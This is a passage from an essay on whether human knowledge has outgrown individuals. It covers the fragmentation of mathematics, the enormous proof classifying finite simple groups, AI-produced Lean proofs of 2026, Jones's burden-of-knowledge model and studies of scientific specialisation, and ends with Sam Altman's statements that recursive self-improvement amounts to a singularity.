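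Of the three thresholds, only this one falls near the recent decades in which, on the gradual view, civilisation passed into a singularity. It still has no single date, because fields pass it one after another as they grow, and researchers can respond by dividing a field into smaller ones. Mathematics is a good field to examine, because mathematicians have long said that no one can know all of it.

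## Mathematics: a field no one knows whole

People who argue that knowledge has outgrown the individual often choose mathematics as their example, because its results are exact and cumulative. Chemists abandoned phlogiston theory, but Euclid's proof from about 300 BC that there are infinitely many primes is still valid. New theorems add to the old ones and hardly ever replace them. So it seems more reasonable to ask what share of mathematics one person knows than to ask the same about politics or cooking.

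### The last universal mathematicians

Admirers have called at least three men the last universal mathematician. The earliest was Carl Friedrich Gauss (1777–1855), who did fundamental work in number theory, statistics and the geometry of curved surfaces. He also calculated the orbit of Ceres so that astronomers could find it again, and spent years surveying the kingdom of Hanover.

In *Men of Mathematics* (1937), the writer E. T. Bell titled his chapter on Henri Poincaré (1854–1912) "The Last Universalist", because he thought no one since had worked across nearly all of pure and applied mathematics. Poincaré created much of modern topology and found chaotic motion in the equations for three bodies that attract one another. But he sometimes missed work close to his own. In 1881 he named a class of functions after Lazarus Fuchs. When Felix Klein objected, Poincaré said he would have chosen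 another name if he had known of Hermann Schwarz's work.

David Hilbert (1862–1943) worked on algebra, number theory, geometry, analysis, physics and logic. In 1900 he set out 23 problems from across mathematics, and mathematicians worked on them for the next century. He usually spent several years on one branch before moving to another, so he was following fewer branches at any one time than he worked on over his lifetime.

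These men have a better claim to the title than Thomas Young, since each did leading work in many branches of the mathematics of his day. But that claim rests on what they produced, and nobody tested how much of other people's mathematics they knew.

In 1900, Hilbert asked whether mathematics would split into branches whose specialists hardly understood one another. He neither expected nor wanted this. He thought every real advance brought sharper tools and simpler methods, which made older work easier to follow or unnecessary, so one person could still find their way around the whole subject.

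John von Neumann was less hopeful half a century later. In a story that Life magazine printed soon after his death in 1957, he was asked what percentage of mathematics a person might hope to understand and, after a few seconds' thought, said about 28%. People often retell this as an estimate of how much he himself understood, but the question was about anyone. Stanislaw Ulam similarly wrote in an obituary of von Neumann that he had doubted one person could have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics.

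In his 1976 autobiography, Ulam recalls estimating in his head, while giving a talk in Princeton, that mathematicians were publishing about 100,000 theorems a year. Two younger mathematicians in the audience then went to the library, multiplied the number of journals by the papers in each and the theorems in each paper, and got nearly 200,000. A mathematician who spent ten minutes on each theorem, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 17 years to get through one year's theorems.

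The two estimates are inconsistent if knowing mathematics means knowing theorems. To keep up with 28% of 200,000 theorems a year, von Neumann would have had to learn more than 150 a day. He probably meant the share of subjects whose main ideas and methods a person could follow, and that share depends on how one divides mathematics into subjects.

### How the subject divided

Mathematicians have officially divided their field by topic since 1868, when a Berlin yearbook, the *Jahrbuch über die Fortschritte der Mathematik*, began sorting new papers that way. Its successors still do.

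| Date | Main headings | Finest categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1868 | 12 | 38 |
| About 1980 | About 60 | About 3,400 |
| 2020 | 63 | About 6,000 |

Between 1868 and 1980 the number of fine categories doubled about every 17 years, roughly as fast as the number of scientific papers has grown. Between 1980 and 2020 the number of categories less than doubled. If the number of mathematics papers kept growing at the same rate as scientific papers overall, there were about five times as many in 2020 as in 1980, so the average category had more papers in 2020.

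These counts are only a rough guide to fragmentation, because editors create categories to help people find papers. Mathematicians can also work across categories. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by connecting elliptic curves and modular forms, two kinds of object that had once seemed to have little to do with each other. Hilbert was counting on such connections. But a specialist in one of the connected branches may need years to learn the other.

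### The enormous theorem

Some single results have also become too large for almost anyone to know. The best-known case is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry.

A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing two in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group. Groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The cube's rotations break down into one simple group with 3 members and three with 2 (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24).

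The theorem lists every finite simple group:

- Cyclic groups with a prime number of members, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon.
- Alternating groups, which contain half of the ways to rearrange five or more objects, namely those that take an even number of swaps.
- Groups of Lie type, sixteen infinite families that mathematicians build from finite number systems.
- The 26 sporadic groups, which fit none of these families. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 members.

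Proving that the list is complete is much harder than finding the groups on it. Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* explains the strategy, which is to suppose that a simple group is missing from the list and take the smallest such group. Any simple group inside it is smaller and so must be on the list. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of members. The missing group must therefore contain a transformation that cancels itself when done twice. The transformations that give the same result whether done before or after this one form a smaller group. Mathematicians study that smaller group to try to show that the whole group must be on the list after all. They split the work into cases, some of which took hundreds of pages.

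The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). At five pages every working day, reading it would take about twelve years. That is within one career, but Ronald Solomon, who studied the proof all his working life, said, "I don't know that anyone has read everything".

Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, declared the proof finished in 1981, but an 800-page part about "quasithin" groups, one of the small cases, had a gap. *The Classification* recounts that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it with about 1,200 pages, published in November 2004. They found no new groups. In an article that year, reprinted in part in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that mathematicians had been using the theorem since about 1980 and had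 settled nearly all the major older problems about finite groups. So they had relied on an incomplete proof for more than twenty years. Their trust turned out to be justified, though the proof could in principle have missed another simple group.

### A race to write it down

Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had already decided to write a second proof, all in one place, and they recruited Solomon in 1982. They hoped to cut the 15,000 pages to 3,000 or 4,000. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out.

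In 2015, Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes* reported that Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon might be the only living people who understood the proof. The youngest was 66. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Few younger mathematicians wanted to spend years on a theorem that others had already proved. Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, was an exception.

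In 2018 Solomon expected the series to need twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023, but it was still incomplete that year. As with Fogbank, the group could lose what it knew if too few members passed it on. The printed articles preserve only part of that knowledge, since some of the original ones cited papers that never appeared.

### Polymath

Some mathematicians have tried to help groups make better use of what their members know. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to solve a problem together by posting small, unfinished ideas. Over 37 days, 27 people posted roughly 800 mathematical comments and found a new proof of a result in combinatorics, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Gowers called the project Polymath.

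A later Polymath project shows more clearly how this helps with specialisation. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Some Polymath participants searched by computer for tightly packed patterns of numbers, while others improved the estimates of how evenly primes are spread, so nobody had to be an expert on every part. Together they lowered Zhang's bound to 4,680, and then to 246 using a new method from James Maynard.

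But participants still have to follow the discussion, and the comments in the first project came to about 170,000 words, as long as two novels. The method also suits problems that people can divide up. Even so, collaboration may be the closest mathematicians can still get to universality. Terence Tao, who took part in several Polymath projects, has worked on an unusually broad set of topics, which Quanta Magazine attributes to his habit of working with people who know different things.

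### What Lean checks

Lean goes further by letting people build on results without having to trust or understand the proofs. It is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Its users share a library called Mathlib, where human experts review the definitions and proofs. A geometer can take a theorem about algebra from the library and know that it holds.

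A small program called the kernel checks each proof. Since the kernel could itself have bugs, people also run proofs through independently written checkers. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes a brief surge in bug discoveries in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

A successful check still doesn't guarantee that the theorem is the one people wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Someone who forgot this would write down a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard therefore recommends comparing the Lean statement with the theorem in the paper, compiling the code, confirming that it proves that statement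 and not an altered one, and making sure that it doesn't rely on a bug in Lean. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the main result.

On 26 October 2026, Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that dozens of AI agents working under its staff had written the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The work took 24 days and came to 43.1 million lines. The agents also found 34 notable problems in the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true although its published proof was wrong (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*).

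Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked, presumably because a wrong definition would very likely make the classification false. If the definitions are right, mathematicians no longer have to rely on four ageing experts to know that the theorem is correct. But nobody can learn group theory from 43 million lines of code, so the experts' explanations are as valuable as before.

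Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics most for its reliability, which formal proof increases. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Its example is Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had seriously doubted. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

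### The AI proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is different, because no proof of it had survived checking. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed. A standard formula gives about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 when the limit is one million.

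On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

Volunteers compiled the code and ran it through several independent checkers, one of which accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, so the doubt about definitions that remains for the finite simple groups does not apply here.

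Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading it at five pages every working day would take 200 years. Rewriting might shorten it a great deal, though nobody yet knows how much of the length is padding. If it shrank by as much as Gorenstein hoped to shrink the classification, reading it would still take 40 to 50 years.

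Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the apparent proof only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. He wonders how many more such results from AI will arrive in the meantime. At dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked him whether a proof was still several years off, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. AI had already proved a weaker form of the hypothesis that autumn.

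Some AI results of 2026 are much shorter. In July Claude disproved the old Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough for a tweet. Leading mathematicians then collaborated on a blog to work out why the conjecture fails. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told Scientific American in *The summer AI ate math* that this was "only a happy story", because people understood more afterward. So an AI system's proof can still be easy for people to learn from.

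### One system for every branch

The Riemann proof seems to combine many areas of mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote after a very early look that the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people, if any, could use all of that work at once.

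In this sense AI does reverse the fragmentation, and it can also help specialists directly. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the post, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with access to a leading model can follow to check their own papers.

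But a proof can connect branches of mathematics without anyone understanding the connection. Tao warned in July that mathematics was very close to having a major result that "no human can understand and explain". In September, Tao (2026) added that an AI solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians often value a hard problem for the methods they invent while working on it, and fewer people will work on one that is already solved. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October made the imbalance worse. Avigad and colleagues found important mathematics in the papers, but called most of the informal write-ups "impenetrable".

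Explaining results has therefore become a bottleneck, much as testing did in the workshop once cutting and fitting were fast. AI might speed up explanation too. In October, Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) invited people to try using AI to improve human understanding rather than replace it. Alpöge's 250,000 pages show that a model may be able to find a proof but still explain it poorly. That could change quickly, and Alpöge can help explain the work, since he guided it for months.

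Mathematicians who accept this future differ about what will be left for them. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July and announced that he was leaving for OpenAI to work on AI safety. He looks forward to an endless library of AI results for people to study. Vakil thinks mathematics will remain human as long as people find meaning in it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT sees a lot of value in having human experts involved, but doesn't know how long that will last or how to train the next ones.

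Others doubt that reading a machine's results is a good substitute for finding one's own. Michael Harris of Columbia University thinks mathematics is about human flourishing and wants mathematicians to act together to resist its mechanisation. Naomi Sweeting of MIT doesn't use AI at all, partly to show students that they don't have to. Geordie Williamson has written papers with AI companies but said he would press a button to make AI go away because "it's all happening too fast".

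Mathematicians also understood less of the Riemann proof when they accepted it than they had of the classification of finite simple groups, which bears on the claim of a gradual singularity. No one understood the whole classification in 1981, but each part had an author who understood it, and mathematicians used this distributed knowledge successfully for decades. In November 2026 they accepted the Riemann proof, although nobody outside the project could yet explain its main ideas and even its author couldn't put it into readable form.

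In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases that no one could check by hand. But people had devised the argument and knew what the computer was checking. By von Neumann's time at the latest, no one person could know all of mathematics, yet people went on directing it without much trouble. If mathematics has now begun to exceed what all mathematicians together can understand, that happened within months and because of AI, which fits Vinge's idea of a singularity better than the gradual one.

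## Inventors and scientists: how far expertise has narrowed

Before she can discover something new, a researcher has to learn enough of a field to reach the edge of what other people already know. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that it grows with each generation, so inventors train for longer, specialise more and depend more on teams.

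People who argue that a gradual singularity has already happened see narrow expertise as a sign that civilisation has passed a threshold, but Jones considers it a drawback because people with narrower expertise have fewer good ideas on their own.

### Jones's model

The model starts from the fact that people can't hand over knowledge as they hand over property. A woman can inherit a factory in a day, but she has to learn engineering from the beginning, at a limited speed. Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that "one must first climb up their backs", and the climb takes longer as knowledge accumulates.

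Newcomers can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing. They can also learn a smaller part of the subject and find colleagues who know the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

In the mathematical version, each area of application, such as aeroplanes or drugs, rests on a circle of basic knowledge. An inventor learns a fraction w of the circle. The depth D is how much there is to learn at each point on it, and it grows as technology advances. Training then costs

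cost of training = (w × D)^e

where e says how steeply the cost rises. Carrying out an idea takes someone from every part of the circle, so a team needs 1/w people, rounded up.

Suppose e is 1, and depth grows as productivity to the power 1.5. When productivity doubles, depth rises about 2.8-fold. Incomes also double, and inventors in the model spend a constant share of their lifetime income on training, so that spending doubles too. Because depth grows faster than training, each inventor can cover only 2/2.8, or about 71%, of the earlier breadth. An inventor who would have known half of the circle now knows about 35% of it, and an idea that took two people takes three.

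People in the model also choose which area to enter. They prefer areas with good opportunities and little to learn, but they avoid crowded ones, so incomes even out across areas. The amount of training evens out too, so inventors in areas with deeper knowledge specialise more and work in larger teams instead of training for longer.

In the long run, productivity grows at the rate

growth rate = (1 − s) × n / (1 − h + c)

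Here n is the yearly growth in the number of researchers, and s measures how much they duplicate one another's work. The number h is positive if existing technology makes new ideas easier to find and negative if it makes them harder. The drag from narrowing expertise is c. If n is 3%, s is 0.5 and h is 0, productivity grows at 1.5% a year without any narrowing. With c = 0.25, it grows at 1.2%. Either way, the number of researchers must keep rising just to keep growth constant, and if n falls to zero, growth eventually fades.

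### Evidence from patents

Jones tested these ideas on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The patents named their inventors, so he could follow individuals from one patent to the next.

| Measure | Period | Trend | Technology categories with the same trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | 1975–1999 | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | 36 of 36 |
| Age at first invention | 1985–1999 | Rose by about 0.66 years per decade | 29 of 36 |
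| Chance that a solo inventor changes field between patents | 1975–1993 | Fell by about 6% per decade | 34 of 36 |

The last row is his measure of specialisation. He sorted patents into 414 classes and checked whether an inventor's next patent was in a different class. About 54% of next patents were, so a 6% fall is roughly 3 percentage points. He used only solo inventors, because someone in a team may seem to change field when a colleague supplied the new expertise.

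The age data are the weakest of the three. Patents don't give birth dates, so Jones searched a public website for inventors by name and postcode, and found about 56,000. Only people who had not yet assigned their patent to an employer gave a postcode, so the sample contains too many independent inventors. For the age trend he used about 6,500 people who first appeared between the ages of 25 and 35, which leaves out anyone who started later. But Nobel Prize winners show a similar trend. Over the twentieth century, their age at their great achievement rose by about six years and their age at their highest degree by about four.

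Jones also compared fields. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change field. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every category, from furniture to nuclear technology.

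The model explains this odd combination well, but Jones built it to explain these facts, so the fit is not an independent test. His better argument uses trends over time. If the frontier were no further away than before, people who trained for longer should know more subjects, but they seem to know fewer.

*against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that something is getting harder but doubts that the burden of knowledge is the reason. New ideas may face more obstacles to becoming products, or scientific institutions may waste money. Poor institutions could also delay people's first inventions, for example by making them wait years for a job. It's less clear why poor institutions would make solo inventors stay in one field.

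### Larger teams and fewer generalists

The teams that write research papers have grown too. In 2007 Jones and two colleagues reported on 19.9 million papers. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000, and teams had grown in 170 of 171 subfields. Teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. In the humanities, single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

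Expensive equipment can't explain all of the growth in teamwork, because mathematicians need very little equipment and the share of mathematics papers written by teams still rose from 19% to 57%. The most influential work also shifted toward teams. In the 1950s, a solo author in science was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

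But people may also work in teams because email and flights are cheap, or because laboratories have become more willing to list people as authors. Team size is therefore weak evidence that expertise has narrowed unless other evidence shows that each member knows less.

In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues measured this more directly for 2.3 million scientists. They sorted papers into 292 fields, such as organic chemistry, and called a scientist a specialist if at least half of her first-author papers were in one field, and a generalist otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s.

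Among scientists with at least ten papers, 82% stayed on the same side of the line throughout their careers. The decline therefore probably came mainly from new scientists who were narrower from the start, as Jones's model would predict.

The measure is crude for people who publish little. The sample includes anyone with at least three papers, and a scientist with exactly three counts as a generalist only if all three are in different fields. The result also depends on where the boundaries between fields lie. A chemist who always studies the same molecule could look like a generalist if her papers fall under both organic chemistry and molecular biology.

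Risha and colleagues then compared teams of only generalists with teams of only specialists from different fields. They called a paper disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. After they allowed for team size, year and career age, generalist teams had 31% higher odds of producing a highly disruptive paper. As the number of fields in a team rose from three to ten, the chance of such a paper fell from 5.5% to 4.3% for specialist teams but stayed about the same for generalist teams.

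If this is cause and effect, a team of specialists doesn't fully replace a person who knows several fields. Someone who knows both chemistry and statistics may notice a connection that a chemist and a statistician would miss when talking to each other. But generalists may also choose riskier problems, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. It also leaves out teams that mix generalists and specialists.

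Hill, Yin, Jones and colleagues found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025) that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. They studied 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, and the penalty grew over that time, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. This fits a growing burden of knowledge, since a newcomer to a field has more to learn than before. An anonymous reviewer suggested other explanations in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), such as rewards that arrive late or changes in what journals prefer.

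### Papers narrowed after 2010, but people hardly did

The most detailed recent evidence complicates this picture. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured papers, the work they cite, individual researchers and teams separately. They sampled 500 articles a year from 2010 to 2025 in each of six fields: medicine, engineering, computer science, physics and astronomy, social sciences, and arts and humanities. After removing retracted articles and other unsuitable records, they had 47,959 articles.

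Teams grew by an estimated 37.3% between 2010 and 2022. In engineering, the average rose from 2.3 authors in 2010–2014 to 4.0 in 2023–2025.

Papers also became narrower in topic, but only slightly. Nee and colleagues used OpenAlex, a public database that assigns each paper up to three topics, and scored how far apart each paper's topics were. A paper with three equally important topics scores 0.67 if they come from three different fields and 0.22 if they come from the same subfield. Between 2010 and 2022 the average score fell by 0.014, about 3% of the difference between those two scores. Breadth fell in four fields, stayed flat in computer science and rose slightly in arts and humanities. The result may not hold for science as a whole, because the study covered only six fields and their trends differed.

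The papers did not cite a narrower range of work. In a separate sample of 3,215 articles, the range of cited topics stayed about the same or widened a little. A researcher can write about one narrow question and still use methods from several fields.

To measure individuals' breadth, Nee and colleagues picked one author at random from each paper in a sample and looked at what that person had published in the previous five years. Authors in 2019–2022 were 0.019 broader than authors in 2010–2014, with a margin of error from 0.008 narrower to 0.046 broader. If breadth had fallen by 6%, as Jones's measure did in a decade, the later authors would have been about 0.04 narrower. The two measures are different, so this doesn't contradict Jones's result for earlier inventors, but it suggests that established scientists did not keep narrowing at that pace.

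The sample may miss some of the narrowing. It excludes people with fewer than three earlier papers, and Jones's theory is mostly about newcomers. It also excludes authors with more than 300 papers and teams of more than 20. Twelve years is short compared with a scientific career, so most people active in 2010 were still active in 2022.

Nee and colleagues also found that papers tended to get more citations when their authors had done more earlier work in the same subfield. One standard deviation more of this depth was associated with a citation score about 8% higher, adjusted for field and year. Breadth made no clear difference. These results are compatible with those of Risha and colleagues, because a paper can be highly cited without displacing the work before it.

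### No clear break after 2022

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and researchers soon had AI models that could explain an unfamiliar field, write code and summarise papers. If people specialise because of the burden of knowledge, such help might broaden their expertise again.

Nee and colleagues looked for a break in two ways. First, they projected each field's earlier trend in topic breadth forward to 2023–2025. Papers were narrower than projected in four fields and broader in two, and the average difference could easily be due to chance. Second, they compared 83 subfields and found that papers had not changed more in those that were already close to AI research. The second test is weak because researchers in a subfield that publishes little about AI can still use chatbots every day.

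Individual authors' work was slightly broader in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014, by 0.033. When Nee and colleagues looked only at each person's last ten works, the difference fell by about half and could be due to chance. Part of the increase may just be because people published more.

Larger studies do find changes after 2022. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. They published in an average of 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, which was about 16% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. The rise remained after the researchers allowed for the number of papers.

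It's hard to say how much of this AI caused. Zheng and colleagues estimated AI use from writing style. Scientists whose papers looked more AI-assisted were already broader before 2022, and the gap then widened. Remote work after the pandemic and changes in funding may also have contributed.

Zheng and colleagues also found that the share of generalists had been rising for years, whereas Risha and colleagues found a long decline. The two studies define generalists differently. Zheng and colleagues used 26 broad fields and considered only each person's previous three years of work. They also followed one group of scientists over time, so each year the average member was further into their career and had had more chances to branch out.

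Scientists' jobs within teams got narrower even as they covered more fields. Journals increasingly ask authors to state which of 14 roles they had, such as writing software or analysing data. The average author reported 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025, and co-authors had fewer roles in common.

AI may also replace some co-authors. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, found that after late 2022 the decline slowed or reversed in 22 of 26 fields, and in 11 the share began to rise. Chemistry and physics, where much of the work is done in laboratories or with large instruments, hardly changed.

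These solo authors stayed close to what they had written about with colleagues rather than becoming universal scholars, and their recent papers covered a 23% narrower range than those of people who kept publishing with others. Matsui's explanation is that AI now does some of the coding, statistics and writing that co-authors used to do. He can't show this directly, and some of the extra papers may come from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality papers. Solo papers are still a small minority.

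For *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), Hayati, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers who work across fields. The interviewees relied on AI to fill gaps in their knowledge but kept the search for new ideas for themselves.

Science as a whole could still narrow while individual scientists get broader, if they all move into the same few areas. According to *Risky Business*, an article from the research charity FQxI, James Evans and colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ones. By contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that papers within most large fields spread more evenly over topics after 2022. AI research has itself specialised. *Constructing BERT Models* (2026) reports that papers on later versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, cover fewer concepts than papers on early ones.

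All these data end by 2025, and a paper published in 2023 may describe work that began in 2020. The data therefore can't show how the much stronger AI models of 2026 have affected specialisation.

### Threshold or cost

Narrow expertise can be a threshold even if it reduces what each researcher contributes, provided the number of researchers grows fast enough. If the average researcher's contribution to growth halves over 13 years while the number of researchers doubles, progress continues at the same rate, although each person knows a smaller share of the field. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes an estimate of a similar decline in the United States, where research productivity halves every 13 years.

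In that case, believers in a gradual singularity are right that knowledge has outgrown the individual, and Jones is right that this slows each individual down. The two views conflict only if passing the threshold is supposed to make progress speed up or escape control. In Jones's model, narrowing weakens technological feedback. With a fixed number of researchers, the model is roughly the growth equation dx/dt = a x^(1+b) with

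b = h − c − 1

More drag from narrowing lowers b. In the earlier example, with h = 0 and c = 0.25, b is −1.25, so growth slows quickly unless more people join.

However, Jones assumes that b is below zero, because otherwise his model would have no steady growth path. The model therefore can't rule out runaway progress. If existing technology helped researchers enough to make h greater than 1 + c, growth would speed up even while expertise narrowed. The better evidence against runaway progress is that the number of researchers rose enormously during the twentieth century, but productivity growth did not speed up.

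The narrowing of expertise doesn't give a date for the threshold either. If the share of generalists in Risha and colleagues' data fell in a straight line, specialists became the majority in about 1982. But nothing special happened to science that year, and a stricter definition of a specialist would give a later date. Their result on disruption also fits badly with the idea that people have lost the ability to predict what comes next. If teams of specialists extend existing work more often than they displace it, the research those teams do may be easier to foresee.

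To tell runaway progress from progress kept steady by adding people, researchers need to measure progress and effort separately. Suppose a field improves by 2% a year with 1,000 researchers. If it still improves by 2% a year twenty years later, but with 2,000 researchers, the extra people have kept progress steady. If it improves by 4% with 2,000 researchers, the extra people may explain the whole increase. But if it improves by 4% with still only 1,000, something else has made researchers more productive, and better tools are a likely reason. The most useful cases would be fields where the number of researchers has stopped growing.

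Computers and AI systems would also have to count as research effort. Otherwise, a field that bought ten times as much computing power would seem to be producing more with the same effort. Researchers would also need to know whether the field's own progress had made the extra power available, because only then would there be a feedback loop.

People can publish more papers without discovering more, so counting papers won't work as a measure of progress. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, instead tried to measure the range of ideas by counting the different phrases in the titles of equal batches of about 3,000 articles. In 20 million articles from physics, astronomy and biomedicine, the range of ideas did not always grow when the number of papers did. Large teams also covered a narrower range of ideas than small teams in the same number of articles. A new phrase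 is not necessarily a useful discovery, though, so physical measures such as chip density are better where they exist.

Chip density is one of the few cases with good long-term figures for both progress and effort, and those figures are consistent with the idea that progress stayed steady because more people worked on it. Jones's patent data and the steady productivity growth of the twentieth century also fit this explanation.

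Jones suggested that the burden of knowledge might ease if a scientific revolution made a field simpler to learn or if teaching improved, and that new opportunities might appear fast enough to outweigh it. AI could also ease the burden, because Jones's argument depends on every newcomer starting with almost no knowledge. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can make as many copies as its computers can run, each with everything the model has learned.

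## AI systems that help to build AI systems

A company can put copies of a trained AI model to work on its next model. If each model helps to build a better one, which then helps more with its own successor, the result is recursive self-improvement. Unlike chips, AI models already do some of the research in their own field.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks this process has begun and amounts to a gradual singularity. Unlike others who believe in a gradual singularity, he describes a feedback loop that is only a few years old and involves AI rather than technology in general.

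### Three statements in eighteen months

Altman (2025) wrote in his June essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He admitted that life still looked normal, since robots were not walking the streets and most people did not talk to AI all day. He said people get used to each new ability. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, but soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

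Altman also compared progress to an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Kevin Kelly used the same curve to argue that the singularity is a mirage. The curve fits poorly with the idea of a point of no return, because an exponential curve has no such point. Altman could reply that the threshold lies in what people can still undo, but he did not name anything that people could have undone in 2024 and not in 2025.

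He forecast that systems that could "figure out novel insights" would arrive in 2026, and AI models did prove major theorems that year. This is good evidence that he knows where AI is heading, but it does not show that "singularity" is the right word for it.

Sam Altman was blunter in his next statement, on the Relentless podcast of 25 July 2026, where he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment". He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about it at lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk was making much the same claim about the singularity. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential", as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human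 history is here* (2026) reports.

On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman also described "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement that no longer needs people, as a button that nobody had yet pushed.

Altman placed the world past the event horizon, then in the singularity, and then just before it, while the models kept getting stronger. He was most likely using the word "singularity" for different things. The singularity had begun by 2025 if the word means a loop in which AI helps human researchers, but it had not begun by December 2026 if the loop must run without them. His remarks were casual, so it would be unfair to treat them as definitions, but he has not defined the word elsewhere.

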